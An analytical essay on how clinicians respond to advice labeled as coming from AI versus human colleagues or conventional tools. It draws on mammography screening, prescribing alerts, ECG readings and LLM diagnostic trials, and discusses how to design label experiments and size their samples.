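In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025) later analyzed how the panel treated flags from different readers. Their analysis covered 54,991 of the women, 5,489 of whom had a flag.

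| Who flagged the mammogram | Flagged | Recalled by the panel | Cancer among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25.0%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) |

(The recalls add up to 1,353, five more than the total in the abstract.)

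The panel recalled women about three times as often when only a radiologist had flagged them as when only the AI had, but cancer was far more common among the women recalled after an AI flag. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* took this as a sign that radiologists are less inclined to trust AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the researchers wrote of "differential reliance" on AI and on fellow radiologists, but also acknowledged that the cases flagged only by AI might contain signs that are less obvious to a radiologist.

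That caveat matters a lot because of how the groups were formed. A mammogram in the "AI only" row is one that two radiologists had examined and called normal. Two more radiologists would probably see nothing suspicious either, even if they didn't know the flag came from AI. A mammogram in the "one radiologist only" row contains something that at least one radiologist found suspicious. If a panel recalled women only when it could see a worrying sign for itself, and such signs were visible in 14% of the radiologists' cases and 5% of the AI's, it would produce almost exactly the reported gap even if it had no opinion about AI.

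The panel also knew how the other readers had voted. Dembrower and colleagues suggest in their 2023 paper that panels tended to dismiss an AI flag because two colleagues had already found nothing. That would reflect trust in colleagues rather than distrust of software. Panel members could also have done the first readings. A member who had read a case flagged only by AI had always called it normal, whereas one who had read a case flagged only by radiologists might have raised the flag herself and want to defend it.

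Cancer was found in 22% of the women recalled after AI flags and 3.4% of those recalled after radiologists' flags, but these rates do not necessarily show that the panel demanded more proof from the AI. A panel that recalled every woman whose chance of cancer seemed to exceed 2% could produce the same rates if 86 of the AI's flags looked alarming and the other 1,800 harmless, while 263 of the radiologists' flags looked mildly worrying. A double standard would show up among the women in each group whose cases looked least suspicious but who were still recalled, and the average cancer rates give little information about them.

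Another Swedish study makes general distrust of the software a less likely explanation. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, first without the same Lunit product and then with it at least six weeks later. With the software, 66 readings changed from positive to negative in one reader position and 102 in the other, while only 2 and 4 changed from negative to positive. Roughly a third of the changes to negative were mistakes. Radiologists who ignored the software would not have accepted so many of its negative results. The study had no human adviser, and some readings would have changed on a second look anyway, but the pattern is consistent with radiologists finding it hard to act on a flag when they can't see the problem.

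### The flags that panels dismissed

Doctors did not biopsy the women the Stockholm panel declined to recall, so the 2025 figures can't show how many cancers it dismissed. AuntMinnie reported that the researchers planned to count cancers that appeared later. More missed cancers among the dismissed AI flags would show harm, but not what caused it.

A British study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), had that follow-up from the start. It used old mammograms from 45,602 women and 39 months of later records. One arm kept the original second reading by a radiologist or other trained reader, while the other replaced it with a reading by Google's software. Pairs of readers then settled the cases that needed arbitration, the British equivalent of the Swedish panel's discussion.

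The arbitrators overruled the software on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. Eighty of these cancers were found between screening rounds or at the next round, so they were hard to see. Among the 84 cancers with a recorded location, the software had marked the wrong place in 36, and an arbitrator who saw healthy tissue at the mark had good reason to dismiss it. In 24, the software had marked only the cancer, and if distrust delayed anyone's diagnosis, it most likely did so in these cases. The arbitrators also rightly overruled the software on 2,307 occasions when the woman did not have cancer.

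The Swedish gap may also depend on how the software fits into radiologists' work. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, describes a "safety net" of alerts about suspicious examinations. Radiologists were shown 2,233 alerts, which led to 541 recalls (24%). They also sent 8,032 examinations that the software had tagged as normal to a consensus conference, and 1,905 of these (also 24%) led to recalls. But the recall rate for alerts is 50% if the denominator is the 1,077 that radiologists accepted, and 14% if it is all 3,959 that the software triggered, including those never shown. Depending on the denominator, the results could suggest that German radiologists favour the AI, ignore it or treat it like a colleague.

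Researchers would have to vary the label on real flags to find out whether panels hold AI flags to a different standard. Warren and colleagues could not hide the source from their arbitrators, because the software's marks lay over the images while the human readers' opinions were on paper. An experiment could redraw all the marks in one style, tell half the panels that a flag came from AI and the other half that it came from a colleague, and give both halves the same information about the other readers' decisions. If panels recalled about 5% of the AI's cases and 14% of the radiologists' cases under either label, the images would explain the Swedish gap. If the recall rate for the AI's cases rose to 10% under a colleague's name, more than half of the gap would be due to the label.

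## Conventional clinical tools as the comparison

Suppose a hospital has a sepsis warning that adds up points for temperature, pulse and blood pressure, and a company offers to replace it with an AI warning. Researchers could run two quite different studies, and both would probably be titled "AI versus a conventional tool".

In a label experiment, all the doctors see the same warnings about the same patients, but some are told the warnings come from an AI and others that they come from the points score. In a head-to-head trial, some doctors receive the AI's actual warnings and others the score's, so the hospital learns whether switching would help its patients.

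The result of the head-to-head trial does not predict the result of the label experiment. If the AI detects sepsis two hours earlier than the conventional tool and doctors treat all warnings alike, the AI will do better in the head-to-head trial, but the label experiment will show no difference. If the two systems are equally accurate but doctors check less carefully when they see the label "AI", the AI may do worse in the head-to-head trial, but only the label experiment can show that the label is the reason.

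Either way, the conventional tool is not a neutral baseline, because its mistakes also mislead clinicians.

### False alerts in a prescribing system

The 2017 experiment by Lyell and colleagues shows how strongly ordinary prescribing alerts can do this. In it, 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree used what the researchers described as a prescribing system under development. Each of the nine scenarios gave a short patient history and a list of medicines to prescribe, one of which was unsafe for that patient. A clinical pharmacist rated one of the nine possible prescribing errors as potentially lethal and five as serious.

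In three scenarios, the system correctly warned about the unsafe medicine. In another three, it gave no alerts, and students knew that nothing was checking their work. In the remaining three, it missed the unsafe medicine and warned against a safe one.

| | Missed the unsafe medicine (omission) | Left out the safe medicine (commission) |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alerts | 8.3% | 5.3% |
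| Wrong alerts | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The paper reports "28.7% more" omissions, but this is a difference in percentage points. The rise is nearly 60% relative to the 49.1% that students missed without alerts.

Students could easily have checked the alerts, since each one linked to a standard Australian drug reference. Students were instructed to always look the medicine up and warned that alerts had occasionally been wrong, but they still followed almost two-thirds of the false alerts. If the same figure came from a study of an AI product with no comparison arm, many readers would take it as evidence of over-reliance on AI.

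The commission result is easier to interpret than the omission result. Whenever the system missed an unsafe medicine, it also raised a false alarm about another medicine. Students who removed the flagged medicine may have thought they had found the problem and stopped looking. The 28.7 points therefore combine students' trust that unflagged medicines were safe with distraction by the false alarm. The researchers also advised students to use the drug reference when there were no alerts, which may have made them more careful in those scenarios.

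Students sometimes rejected good advice too. They overrode correct alerts in 8.3% of scenarios, with reasons such as "patient usual dose".

The no-alert scenarios make this experiment more informative than most earlier work. Lyell and Coiera found in their review that few studies reported whether automation bias was statistically significant compared with a control condition.

### Wrong readings printed on electrocardiograms

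Most electrocardiogram machines print a suggested diagnosis with the trace. Novotny, Bond and colleagues, in *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, tested the effect of such suggestions on 30 junior doctors at a Czech hospital, half of them training in cardiology. Each doctor read the same 100 traces three times, with four weeks between rounds. In one round, the traces came with no suggestions. In another, each trace came with one suggestion, and half of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. In the last, each trace came with four suggestions, one of them right.

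When shown a single suggestion, the cardiology trainees accepted 89.6% of the right ones and 30.7% of the wrong ones. The other trainees accepted 87.5% and 42.3%. The difference between the two groups on wrong suggestions could be due to chance (P = .13). Bond, Novotny and colleagues (2018) report in *Automation bias in medicine* that wrong suggestions reduced accuracy by 43% among cardiology trainees and 59% among the others, but they appear to have analysed the same 9,000 readings, so this isn't a replication. Novotny and colleagues cite a smaller, earlier experiment in which wrong suggestions also influenced 30 residents reading 23 traces.

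The researchers' recommendation that machines print several suggestions goes further than the evidence supports. Accuracy was highest with four suggestions, but the right answer was always among them and doctors only had to pick it out. A real machine could print four wrong diagnoses.

In *The Effect of Erroneous Computer Interpretation of ECGs on Resident Decision Making*, residents read a single electrocardiogram, with or without a wrong computer reading. The computer reading had no detectable effect on how they interpreted the trace, but 30% of those who saw it recommended a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of those who did not. Even among residents who independently thought the trace showed a poor blood supply, the figures were 54% and 25%. Perhaps the computer reading made them surer of an opinion they already held. Experiments with AI advice could miss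 this kind of harm if they ask only for a diagnosis.

These errors also affect real patients. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined 988 patients in Swedish primary care whom electrocardiogram software had diagnosed with one of these two heart rhythm disorders. The software was wrong about 89 of them. Doctors failed to correct 36 of those errors, and 12 patients received unnecessary anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause bleeding. The study had no comparison arm, and some of these doctors might have misread the electrocardiograms even without the software.

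Clinicians often say they distrust these readings. Most of those interviewed for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* did not trust current systems, and some had learned during their training to ignore them. If doctors in a label experiment followed a reading more often when it was attributed to an AI than to the electrocardiogram machine, the reason might be the machine's bad reputation rather than special faith in AI.

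### A language model added to the usual resources

The best-known trial of AI against conventional tools tested AI as an addition to those tools rather than a replacement. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, and half could also use ChatGPT with GPT-4.

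Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with the language model and 74% without it. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the model might have slightly harmed performance or usefully improved it. All 22 physicians whose chat transcripts survived had consulted the model, so lack of use doesn't explain the small difference.

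The AI group kept its usual resources, so the trial shows the effect of adding a language model to those resources. Testing whether the model could replace them would have required a group with only the model.

The model alone had a median score of 92%, while the physicians with access to it scored only 76%. Goh and colleagues suggest that this gap may have arisen because the researchers refined the instructions they gave the model, while the physicians wrote their own. The physicians may therefore have received worse answers, so the gap doesn't establish that they under-relied on the model. Counting how often physicians rejected a correct diagnosis from the model in the saved transcripts could help to settle this. The 92% is also imprecise, because it comes from only three runs through the six cases.

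In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues later used the same cases and scoring scheme with a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its own analysis with the clinician's and criticise both. They recruited 70 American clinicians between December 2024 and January 2025. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other group answered first, using conventional resources, and then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers.

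| | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which appears to be the rounded median (89.5%), while the other three figures are means. The trial did not detect a difference between the AI alone and clinicians who used it.

The 75% is the average of the first answers from the clinicians who later received a second opinion, not the result of a separate control group. Their rise from 75% to 82% therefore includes any gain from a second look at the case. The comparison between 85% and 75% is better in this respect because the researchers randomly assigned different clinicians to each group. But the clinicians in the 75% group knew that AI help was coming and may have put less effort into their first answers.

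Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the earlier trial to their collaborative design, because GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both trials. The new trial can't confirm this, since no group used ordinary ChatGPT. Its clinicians also had more experience with AI than the earlier participants, and different people graded the answers.

The trial did find one difference between an AI second opinion and a reference site. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the model had seen them first, but only 3% of the time when it had not. This happened even though the researchers had told the model to disregard the clinician's answers. A points score gives the same result whatever the doctor suspects, but a language model may repeat her mistake in what looks like an independent opinion.

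### What an average score hides

Neither trial reported scores separately for cases in which the AI was right and cases in which it was wrong, so neither can show how much its clinicians over-relied on wrong advice. If r is the share of cases with right advice and S is the mean score on each kind of case, then:

Average score = r × S(right advice) + (1 − r) × S(wrong advice)

Very different behaviour can produce the same average. In this invented example, the AI is right in 90% of cases.

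| | Score with right advice | Score with wrong advice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians who rarely check | 80% | 40% | 76% |
| Physicians who check carefully | 76% | 76% | 76% |

If a control group averaged 74%, both groups would appear to gain 2 points from the AI. But suppose the hospital then used the AI on patients for whom it was right only 70% of the time. The physicians who rarely check would fall to 68%, below the control group, while the careful ones would stay at 76%.

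The control group's scores need splitting in the same way, in case the AI's errors fell on cases that were hard anyway.

In the prescribing experiment, students missed the unsafe medicine 44% of the time across all scenarios with alerts, whether right or wrong, compared with 49% without alerts. This small overall benefit combines a 41-point improvement from correct alerts with a 29-point deterioration from wrong ones. In the electrocardiogram readings, a single suggestion also raised overall accuracy, even though half the suggestions were wrong. Goddard and colleagues noted in their review that most research finds better overall performance with decision support, but that the new errors it introduces often go unrecognised.

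A hospital can also use the separate results for correct and wrong alerts to estimate how accurate a tool needs to be. If a missed unsafe medicine and a wrongly omitted safe one each count as one error, correct alerts prevented about 43 errors per 100 scenarios and wrong alerts added about 86. At those rates, alerts would reduce total errors if they were right in more than about two-thirds of scenarios. The true threshold could be higher, because people may check a more accurate system less often, and the two kinds of error may not be equally harmful.

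A trial that uses an AI's natural errors may have too few of them to measure over-reliance. In the 2024 trial, the physicians with GPT-4 completed 125 cases. If the model had been wrong in a tenth of them, only about a dozen cases would have tested over-reliance. This is one reason to plant errors, as the trial in Pakistan did.

After clinicians received the AI's second opinion, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. The falls show that using the AI could make answers worse, but Everett and colleagues do not report whether the AI's advice was wrong in those cases. Looking for falls in score would also miss cases where the AI confirmed a mistake the clinician had already made.

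### Two risk calculators without their names

A head-to-head trial can also remove the effect of the label by hiding it. In *AI-Assisted Cardiovascular Risk Assessment by General Practitioners in Resource-Constrained Indonesian Settings*, Susanto, Lyell and colleagues asked 102 doctors to estimate ten-year heart and stroke risk for nine fictional patients. Each doctor had no decision support for three patients, a standard American risk calculator for three, and a prototype AI-based calculator for the other three. To avoid a placebo effect, the researchers called the two tools "Risk Calculator 1" and "Risk Calculator 2" and did not reveal which one represented AI.

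Doctors classified risk correctly 27 percentage points more often with the prototype than with no support. They didn't know the prototype represented AI, so faith in AI is unlikely to explain the difference.

However, a general practitioner, not an AI, wrote the prototype's advice, and three cardiologists reviewed it. The same four doctors also wrote or reviewed the correct answers, so the advice was nearly certain to match them. The result shows that doctors benefit from expert advice of this kind, but not that a real AI would give advice that good.

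A comparison between the two calculators would have a similar problem. Three of the nine patients had extra risk factors, such as obesity or a family history of early heart attacks, which the answer key took into account but the standard calculator did not. The tools also presented their results differently, since only the standard calculator gave a percentage.

### One sepsis warning under several names

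One search found no experiment that gave clinicians the same recommendation under two labels, one attributing it to an AI and the other to a risk score, guideline or rule-based alert, but the search could easily have missed a study. The palliative care trial by Bruun and colleagues used labels for a prognostic tool and a clinician, but not for an AI.

The nearest example comes from outside medicine. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), people rated automated decision systems that the researchers called by different names. Trust was about 1.1 points higher for a "statistical model" than for "artificial intelligence" when the system evaluated employees' work, but about 0.3 points lower when it assigned work. The study measured ratings rather than decisions, but its results suggest that the effect of the word "AI" depends on both the task and the conventional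 term that replaces it.

In a clinical version, researchers could show doctors simulated ward patients, with notes and blood results available on separate screens. Some patients would come with the message "High risk of sepsis. Consider blood cultures and antibiotics." One group would read that an AI model had produced the message, a second that a points score had, and a third that a rule had triggered it because several measurements were abnormal. A fourth group would see the message with no source, and a fifth would see no warnings. The three named sources would have the same stated track record, such as eight in ten warnings being correct.

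The false warnings would need careful design because a doctor can add up a points score herself. If a patient's score were obviously low, she would spot a false warning labeled as a points score but might accept the same warning from an AI. The researchers should therefore choose patients whose scores really are high for another reason, such as bleeding that causes a fast pulse and low blood pressure, so that the false warning is believable under every label.

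Some patients with sepsis should have no warning, so that the researchers can also measure omissions. Unlike those in the prescribing experiment, these patients should not have a false alarm about something else. The researchers would record whether each doctor opened the blood results and whether she prescribed antibiotics.

Suppose false warnings led doctors to give unnecessary antibiotics to 40% of patients without sepsis when the warnings were labeled as coming from the points score, and to 42% when they were labeled as coming from the AI. The hospital would then have little reason to consider the AI label especially dangerous. If the AI figure were 55%, with no matching rise in antibiotic use after correct warnings, the label would probably be making doctors check less.

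The experiment would have to be large. If doctors follow about half the false warnings and every decision is independent, detecting a 10-point difference between two labels would take about 390 decisions per label. But some doctors are more trusting than others, so four decisions by one doctor provide less information than four by different doctors. With four false warnings per doctor and a correlation of 0.2 between one doctor's decisions, each label would need about 155 doctors. Detecting a 4-point difference would take nearly 1,000. With only 50 doctors per label, the experiment would be likely to detect only differences of about 18 points or more.

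## How a label comparison can mislead

The sepsis experiment proposed above randomly assigns doctors to see the same warning labeled either "AI model" or "points score". Random assignment makes the two groups alike before they read the label, but the labels could still lead them to different beliefs about the patient or the warning. That difference could be mistaken for a reaction to AI.

### One word changes several beliefs

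Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, set out the condition that such an experiment has to meet. Two versions of a scenario are information equivalent if they change what participants believe about the factor under study and nothing else. If B is what a participant believes about everything in the background, then:

B(AI label) = B(human label)

Their main example comes from political science. They asked 3,080 Americans whether they would support attacking a country building nuclear weapons. Some read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. In the basic version of the text, the word "democracy" changed participants' beliefs about all ten background features the researchers asked about. Participants thought the democracy was richer, for example, and more likely to be an American ally. Their reluctance to attack it might have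 come from any of these beliefs.

The labels "AI" and "Dr Johnson" probably also lead doctors to make different assumptions about the advice. A doctor may assume that Dr Johnson saw the patient's earlier films, or that the hospital sends the hard films to humans. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (2026) cites a proposal that patients prefer human advice partly because they think algorithms overlook what is unique about them. Doctors might believe something similar.

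The most obvious problem is that participants may believe one source is more accurate, so the accuracy stated for the two sources has to match. Matching the figures solves only part of the problem. When Dafoe and colleagues added details to their scenario, beliefs became more similar on the features they had specified and on closely related ones, but not on the rest. Telling participants to think about the situation in general terms didn't help. A doctor who reads that both sources are 80% accurate may still think that the AI fails on odd, easy films and the radiologist on hard ones. She will then trust the AI more when a film looks hard.

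Researchers can also state what each source saw and how it received the film, but too many details make a scenario implausible. For example, few doctors know a radiologist who sees no patient history and never answers questions.

Of the methods Dafoe and colleagues tried, writing a chance event into the scenario worked best. For the X-rays, the text could say that the hospital randomly sends half of its films to an AI and half to a radiologist. The doctor then can't infer from the label how hard the film is. The text should also state the odds. When a similar scenario used a lottery for childcare places, some beliefs still differed between groups, perhaps because participants inferred different odds from winning and losing. A lottery also can't equalise what doctors think of AI and radiologists in general.

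Researchers can check any wording of the label by asking both groups, after the last case, how accurate the source was and whether it had seen the patient's history. Dafoe and colleagues call these questions placebo tests because the answers should not differ between the groups.

Doctors may believe that advice labeled "AI" is more or less accurate than the same advice labeled as human. Whether that difference is a flaw in the comparison depends on the question. A hospital deciding whether to print "AI" on the screen needs to know the label's whole effect, including any effect on believed accuracy. A researcher asking whether doctors defer to AI more than they think its accuracy warrants has to keep believed accuracy the same for both labels.

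### Which AI, and which expert

The label "human expert" can refer to a fellow resident or a professor, and "AI" can refer to a tested product or a chatbot. Gaube and colleagues described an AI with a record on par with experts, Festor and colleagues described one that nobody had evaluated prospectively, and the trial in Pakistan used ChatGPT.

Suppose doctors follow 42% of wrong advice from a resident, 52% from a professor, 44% from a chatbot and 54% from a licensed product. A researcher who compares the product with the resident would conclude that the AI label adds 12 points, while one who compares the chatbot with the professor would conclude that the label subtracts 8. The AI average is only 2 points higher than the human average, which is far from either result.

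Researchers with enough participants can use two descriptions on each side and report all four results. If they have too few for that, they should pick the two sources that doctors would choose between in practice and name both in the conclusion.

### Doctors who doubt the label

Some doctors will suspect that a researcher made up CHEST-AI. Their doubts dilute the label effect, and a standard correction divides the measured difference by the difference in belief:

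Effect among those whom the label convinces = label effect / difference in the share who believe that the source was an AI

Suppose doctors follow wrong advice 44% of the time under the AI label and 40% under the human label, and 85% of the first group and 5% of the second believe that an AI gave the advice. Dividing the 4-point difference in following wrong advice by the 80-point difference in belief (4 / 0.80) gives an effect of 5 points among doctors whom the label convinces. This correction works only if the label affects decisions through that belief alone, which is the information equivalence condition again.

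Excluding doctors who doubt the label can bias the comparison, because they may also be the ones who catch wrong advice. If "CHEST-AI" arouses more suspicion than "Dr Johnson", excluding doubters leaves the AI group with a larger share of trusting doctors. The groups could then differ even if the label had no effect on how doctors used the advice. The main analysis should include everyone, and doctors should be asked whether they believed the label only after the last case, so that the question doesn't make them suspicious.

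A false label also deceives the participants. Researchers should explain afterwards who wrote the advice and which recommendations were wrong, since a doctor might otherwise apply a false diagnostic rule to patients or trust a product that does not exist. If all the participants work in one hospital, those who take part early may tell later participants about the deception. Delaying the explanation until everyone has finished prevents this, but leaves some doctors misinformed for longer.

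Researchers can avoid false statements about the source of advice in two ways. They can use real advice and either reveal or withhold its source, or they can choose cases on which an AI and a radiologist independently made the same recommendation, so that either label is true. The second method is seriously limited for studying AI errors, because it keeps only the mistakes that both sources make.

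### Errors that an AI would not make

In studies that give identical advice under both labels, a person usually writes the wrong advice and includes findings that support the wrong diagnosis, as in the 2021 X-ray experiment.

Language models often make other kinds of errors. *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* (2026) found five recurring faults in the models' wrong diagnoses. In one, the model ignored negative test results. In another, it recognised clues to a rare disease but still chose a common one. A doctor who reads the model's reasoning might notice those clues, which would make this error easier to catch than a coherent false report.

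The mix of errors also changes as models improve. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* (2025) sorted 928 wrong answers from seven models by cause. Missing knowledge explained 32% of the errors made by Gemini 1.0 Pro but none of those made by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which mostly misinterpreted clues (55%) or ignored them (39%). Both models are now far out of date, so even advice that accurately imitated their errors might not reflect the mistakes doctors meet today.

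It also matters which cases each adviser gets wrong. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five models from 2023 and 2024 on 2,133 written cases. The models failed to list the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, and an individual physician supplied it in 30% to 38% of those. Physicians and models therefore make partly different mistakes, but they still tend to miss the same cases. The figures imply that the best model and a physician both missed the diagnosis in about 24% of cases, compared with 17% if their misses were unrelated.

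Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, criticise simulated AIs for leaving out the correlation between AI and human errors. Random errors fall more often than a real AI's errors on cases that doctors would have got right, so they could exaggerate the advice effect. Their influence on the label effect is harder to predict.

Studies can avoid this problem by varying the advice's true origin and its label independently, as the financial advice experiments did with style and label. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design without false labels. Four radiologists gave second readings of mammograms from 220 women. The study randomly assigned whether the first reading came from a commercial AI or from one of five radiologists and, separately, whether the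 second reader knew which. Marks from the AI and the radiologists looked alike.

With the correctness of the first reading held constant, the odds of a correct final decision were 2.14 times as high after an AI reading as after a human one (95% interval 1.45 to 3.15). Healthy suspicion of AI may not explain this difference, because the second readers did not know the source for half of the cases and some of the AI's mistakes were easy to dismiss. The readers rejected 63% of its false marks on large benign calcifications but only 21% of those on benign masses.

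The design could separate the two explanations, but the analysis did not, because its statistical model has terms for an AI first reader and for disclosure but not for their interaction. Adding an interaction term would show whether second readers corrected the AI more often when they knew it was an AI.

In a study by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers corrected the first reading in 19.1% of cases when they knew its source and 13.6% when they did not (P = .03). The abstract presents this as the effect of disclosing that the first reader was AI, but the percentages combine AI and human first readers. The study had only four second readers, too few to represent radiologists in general, and one author works for the software's maker.

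### Length, confidence and the chance to ask back

Real advice from an AI often looks different from a colleague's, and format alone can have a large effect. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with images. One group had no help. The other three had advice from GPT-4, which one group saw as a short answer, another as a ranked list of five diagnoses and the third as a step-by-step explanation. The short answers averaged 63 words and the other two formats around 200.

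Step-by-step explanations raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no advice. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 25% to 31% of cases with the short answer and in 30% with the step-by-step explanation. With the ranked list, they gave its top diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases.

Some of this gap arose because GPT-4 was wrong more often in some formats than in others (on five, seven and four of the 20 cases). When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases on which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the step-by-step explanation no longer had a significant advantage. Still, if format accounts for even a quarter of the gap, its effect is larger than the label effects in most of the experiments described so far. If the AI offers a ranked list and the consultant writes one sentence, researchers could easily mistake the effect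 of the list for an effect of the AI label.

Stated confidence can also cause under-reliance. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (2025), pharmacists checked whether prescriptions had been filled with the right medicine. They more often rejected correctly filled medicines, against the AI's advice, when the AI displayed its uncertainty than when using an AI that displayed none. A hesitant colleague might have the same effect.

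Doctors can also ask questions of a colleague and, now, of many AI systems. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, 24 of the 27 clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first then conversed with it, as did 29 of the 43 who gave their own answer first. Doctors can't ask questions in an experiment that shows fixed text, whichever label it carries, but they may miss the chance more under Dr Johnson's name because they expect to be able to phone him. Researchers could instead provide the same chat window under both names, with the same hidden source answering.

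For a label experiment, then, everything except the name should match. To learn about format, researchers should vary the format under one name.

### Before or after the doctor's own judgement

Doctors usually look at a case before they consult a colleague. Comparing a colleague's advice with software that displays its finding at once therefore mixes the effect of the source with the effect of timing. Steyvers and Kumar distinguish four arrangements: advice shown with the case, after a first answer, on request, or after a delay. They found mixed evidence on which works best.

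Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, shows how much the timing of advice can matter. Trainee teachers in China chose a teaching plan and a rationale for 12 classroom scenarios, and half of the AI recommendations were misleading. When the advice was misleading, trainees who had to answer before seeing it had 1.91 times the odds of a correct final answer (1.41 to 2.59) compared with those who saw it first, and they copied the misleading recommendation less often. All the advice carried an AI label, so answering first might protect equally well against bad advice from a senior teacher.

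Everett and colleagues found no clear effect of order. Clinicians who saw the AI first scored 3.0 percentage points higher than those who saw it second, with an interval from −1.7 to 7.6. Their score averages results across right and wrong advice, so it could fail to show an effect like the one Yan found.

When people can choose whether to see advice, it is also harder to tell why they follow it. In the first study in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 80 members of the public judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Participants asked for the AI's prediction on 27% of the pairs where it was optional, and followed it more often than when it appeared automatically. People may trust advice that they have asked for, or they may ask when they are unsure and would follow anyone's advice. Overall accuracy was about the same either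 way. The AI was right on 92.5% of pairs, which left only about six wrong predictions per person in each condition, and the researchers suspect that this was too few to show a difference.

Recording clinicians' first answers can help show whether they were following the AI when they switched to a wrong diagnosis. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one in 46 of 1,300 assessments after seeing the AI's output. In 33 of those 46, the AI had agreed with the correct first diagnosis, so the clinicians were not following its recommendation.

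A label experiment should use the same timing for both labels. If researchers suspect that timing matters more for one source, they can show each label to some doctors before they answer and to others afterward.

### Trust that takes months

Steyvers and Kumar pointed out in 2023 that most experiments last a single session and reveal little about how beliefs about AI change over time. A doctor who regularly uses a tool that is right 95% of the time will see 19 correct recommendations for every wrong one, and will come to trust it. She never builds up that trust in an experiment with eight cases where the tool gives the wrong recommendation in two.

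Experience with an AI could raise or lower trust in it. Kokje and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied on an AI more after feedback had repeatedly shown it to be right. The pharmacists' study cites research in which AI errors caused a lasting loss of trust.

Long use also creates habits that a label cannot reproduce. The German screening study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that some radiologists read all the examinations tagged as normal in the AI-supported viewer, then switched to other software for the rest. They did this partly for convenience, because the two viewers did not share annotations well.

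Researchers could give doctors simulated cases when a tool is introduced and again after three and six months of use, since planting errors in real patients' care would be unethical. Each round would include wrong advice under both the AI and human labels. The human label should name a colleague the doctors have known for as long as they have had the tool.

### How many doctors a comparison needs

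Label effects are probably small, so many experiments have too few participants to find them. The numbers of doctors given for the sepsis experiment come from a standard formula. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of wrong advice that doctors follow under the two labels. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each arm needs about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

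Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% requires about 385 independent judgements per arm, while detecting a rise from 40% to 45% requires about 1,530. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference.

Only judgements of wrong advice count here. Testing whether the label also changes responses to right advice requires more judgements. If the label raises how often people follow wrong advice from 40% to 50%, but they still follow right advice 80% of the time, detecting the interaction takes about 635 judgements each of wrong and right advice under each label.

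The formula assumes independent judgements. If each doctor makes m judgements and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the total has to grow by a factor called the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The table keeps the correlation of 0.2 assumed for the sepsis experiment.

| Wrong recommendations per doctor | Judgements per arm, 40% to 50% | Doctors per arm, 40% to 50% | Doctors per arm, 40% to 45% |
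|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 385 | 385 | 1,530 |
| 2 | 462 | 231 | 918 |
| 4 | 616 | 154 | 612 |
| 10 | 1,078 | 108 | 429 |
| 20 | 1,848 | 93 | 368 |

Each additional case per doctor reduces the number of doctors needed by less than the one before. At this correlation, detecting a 10-point difference would take at least 77 doctors per arm, however many cases each doctor reviewed.

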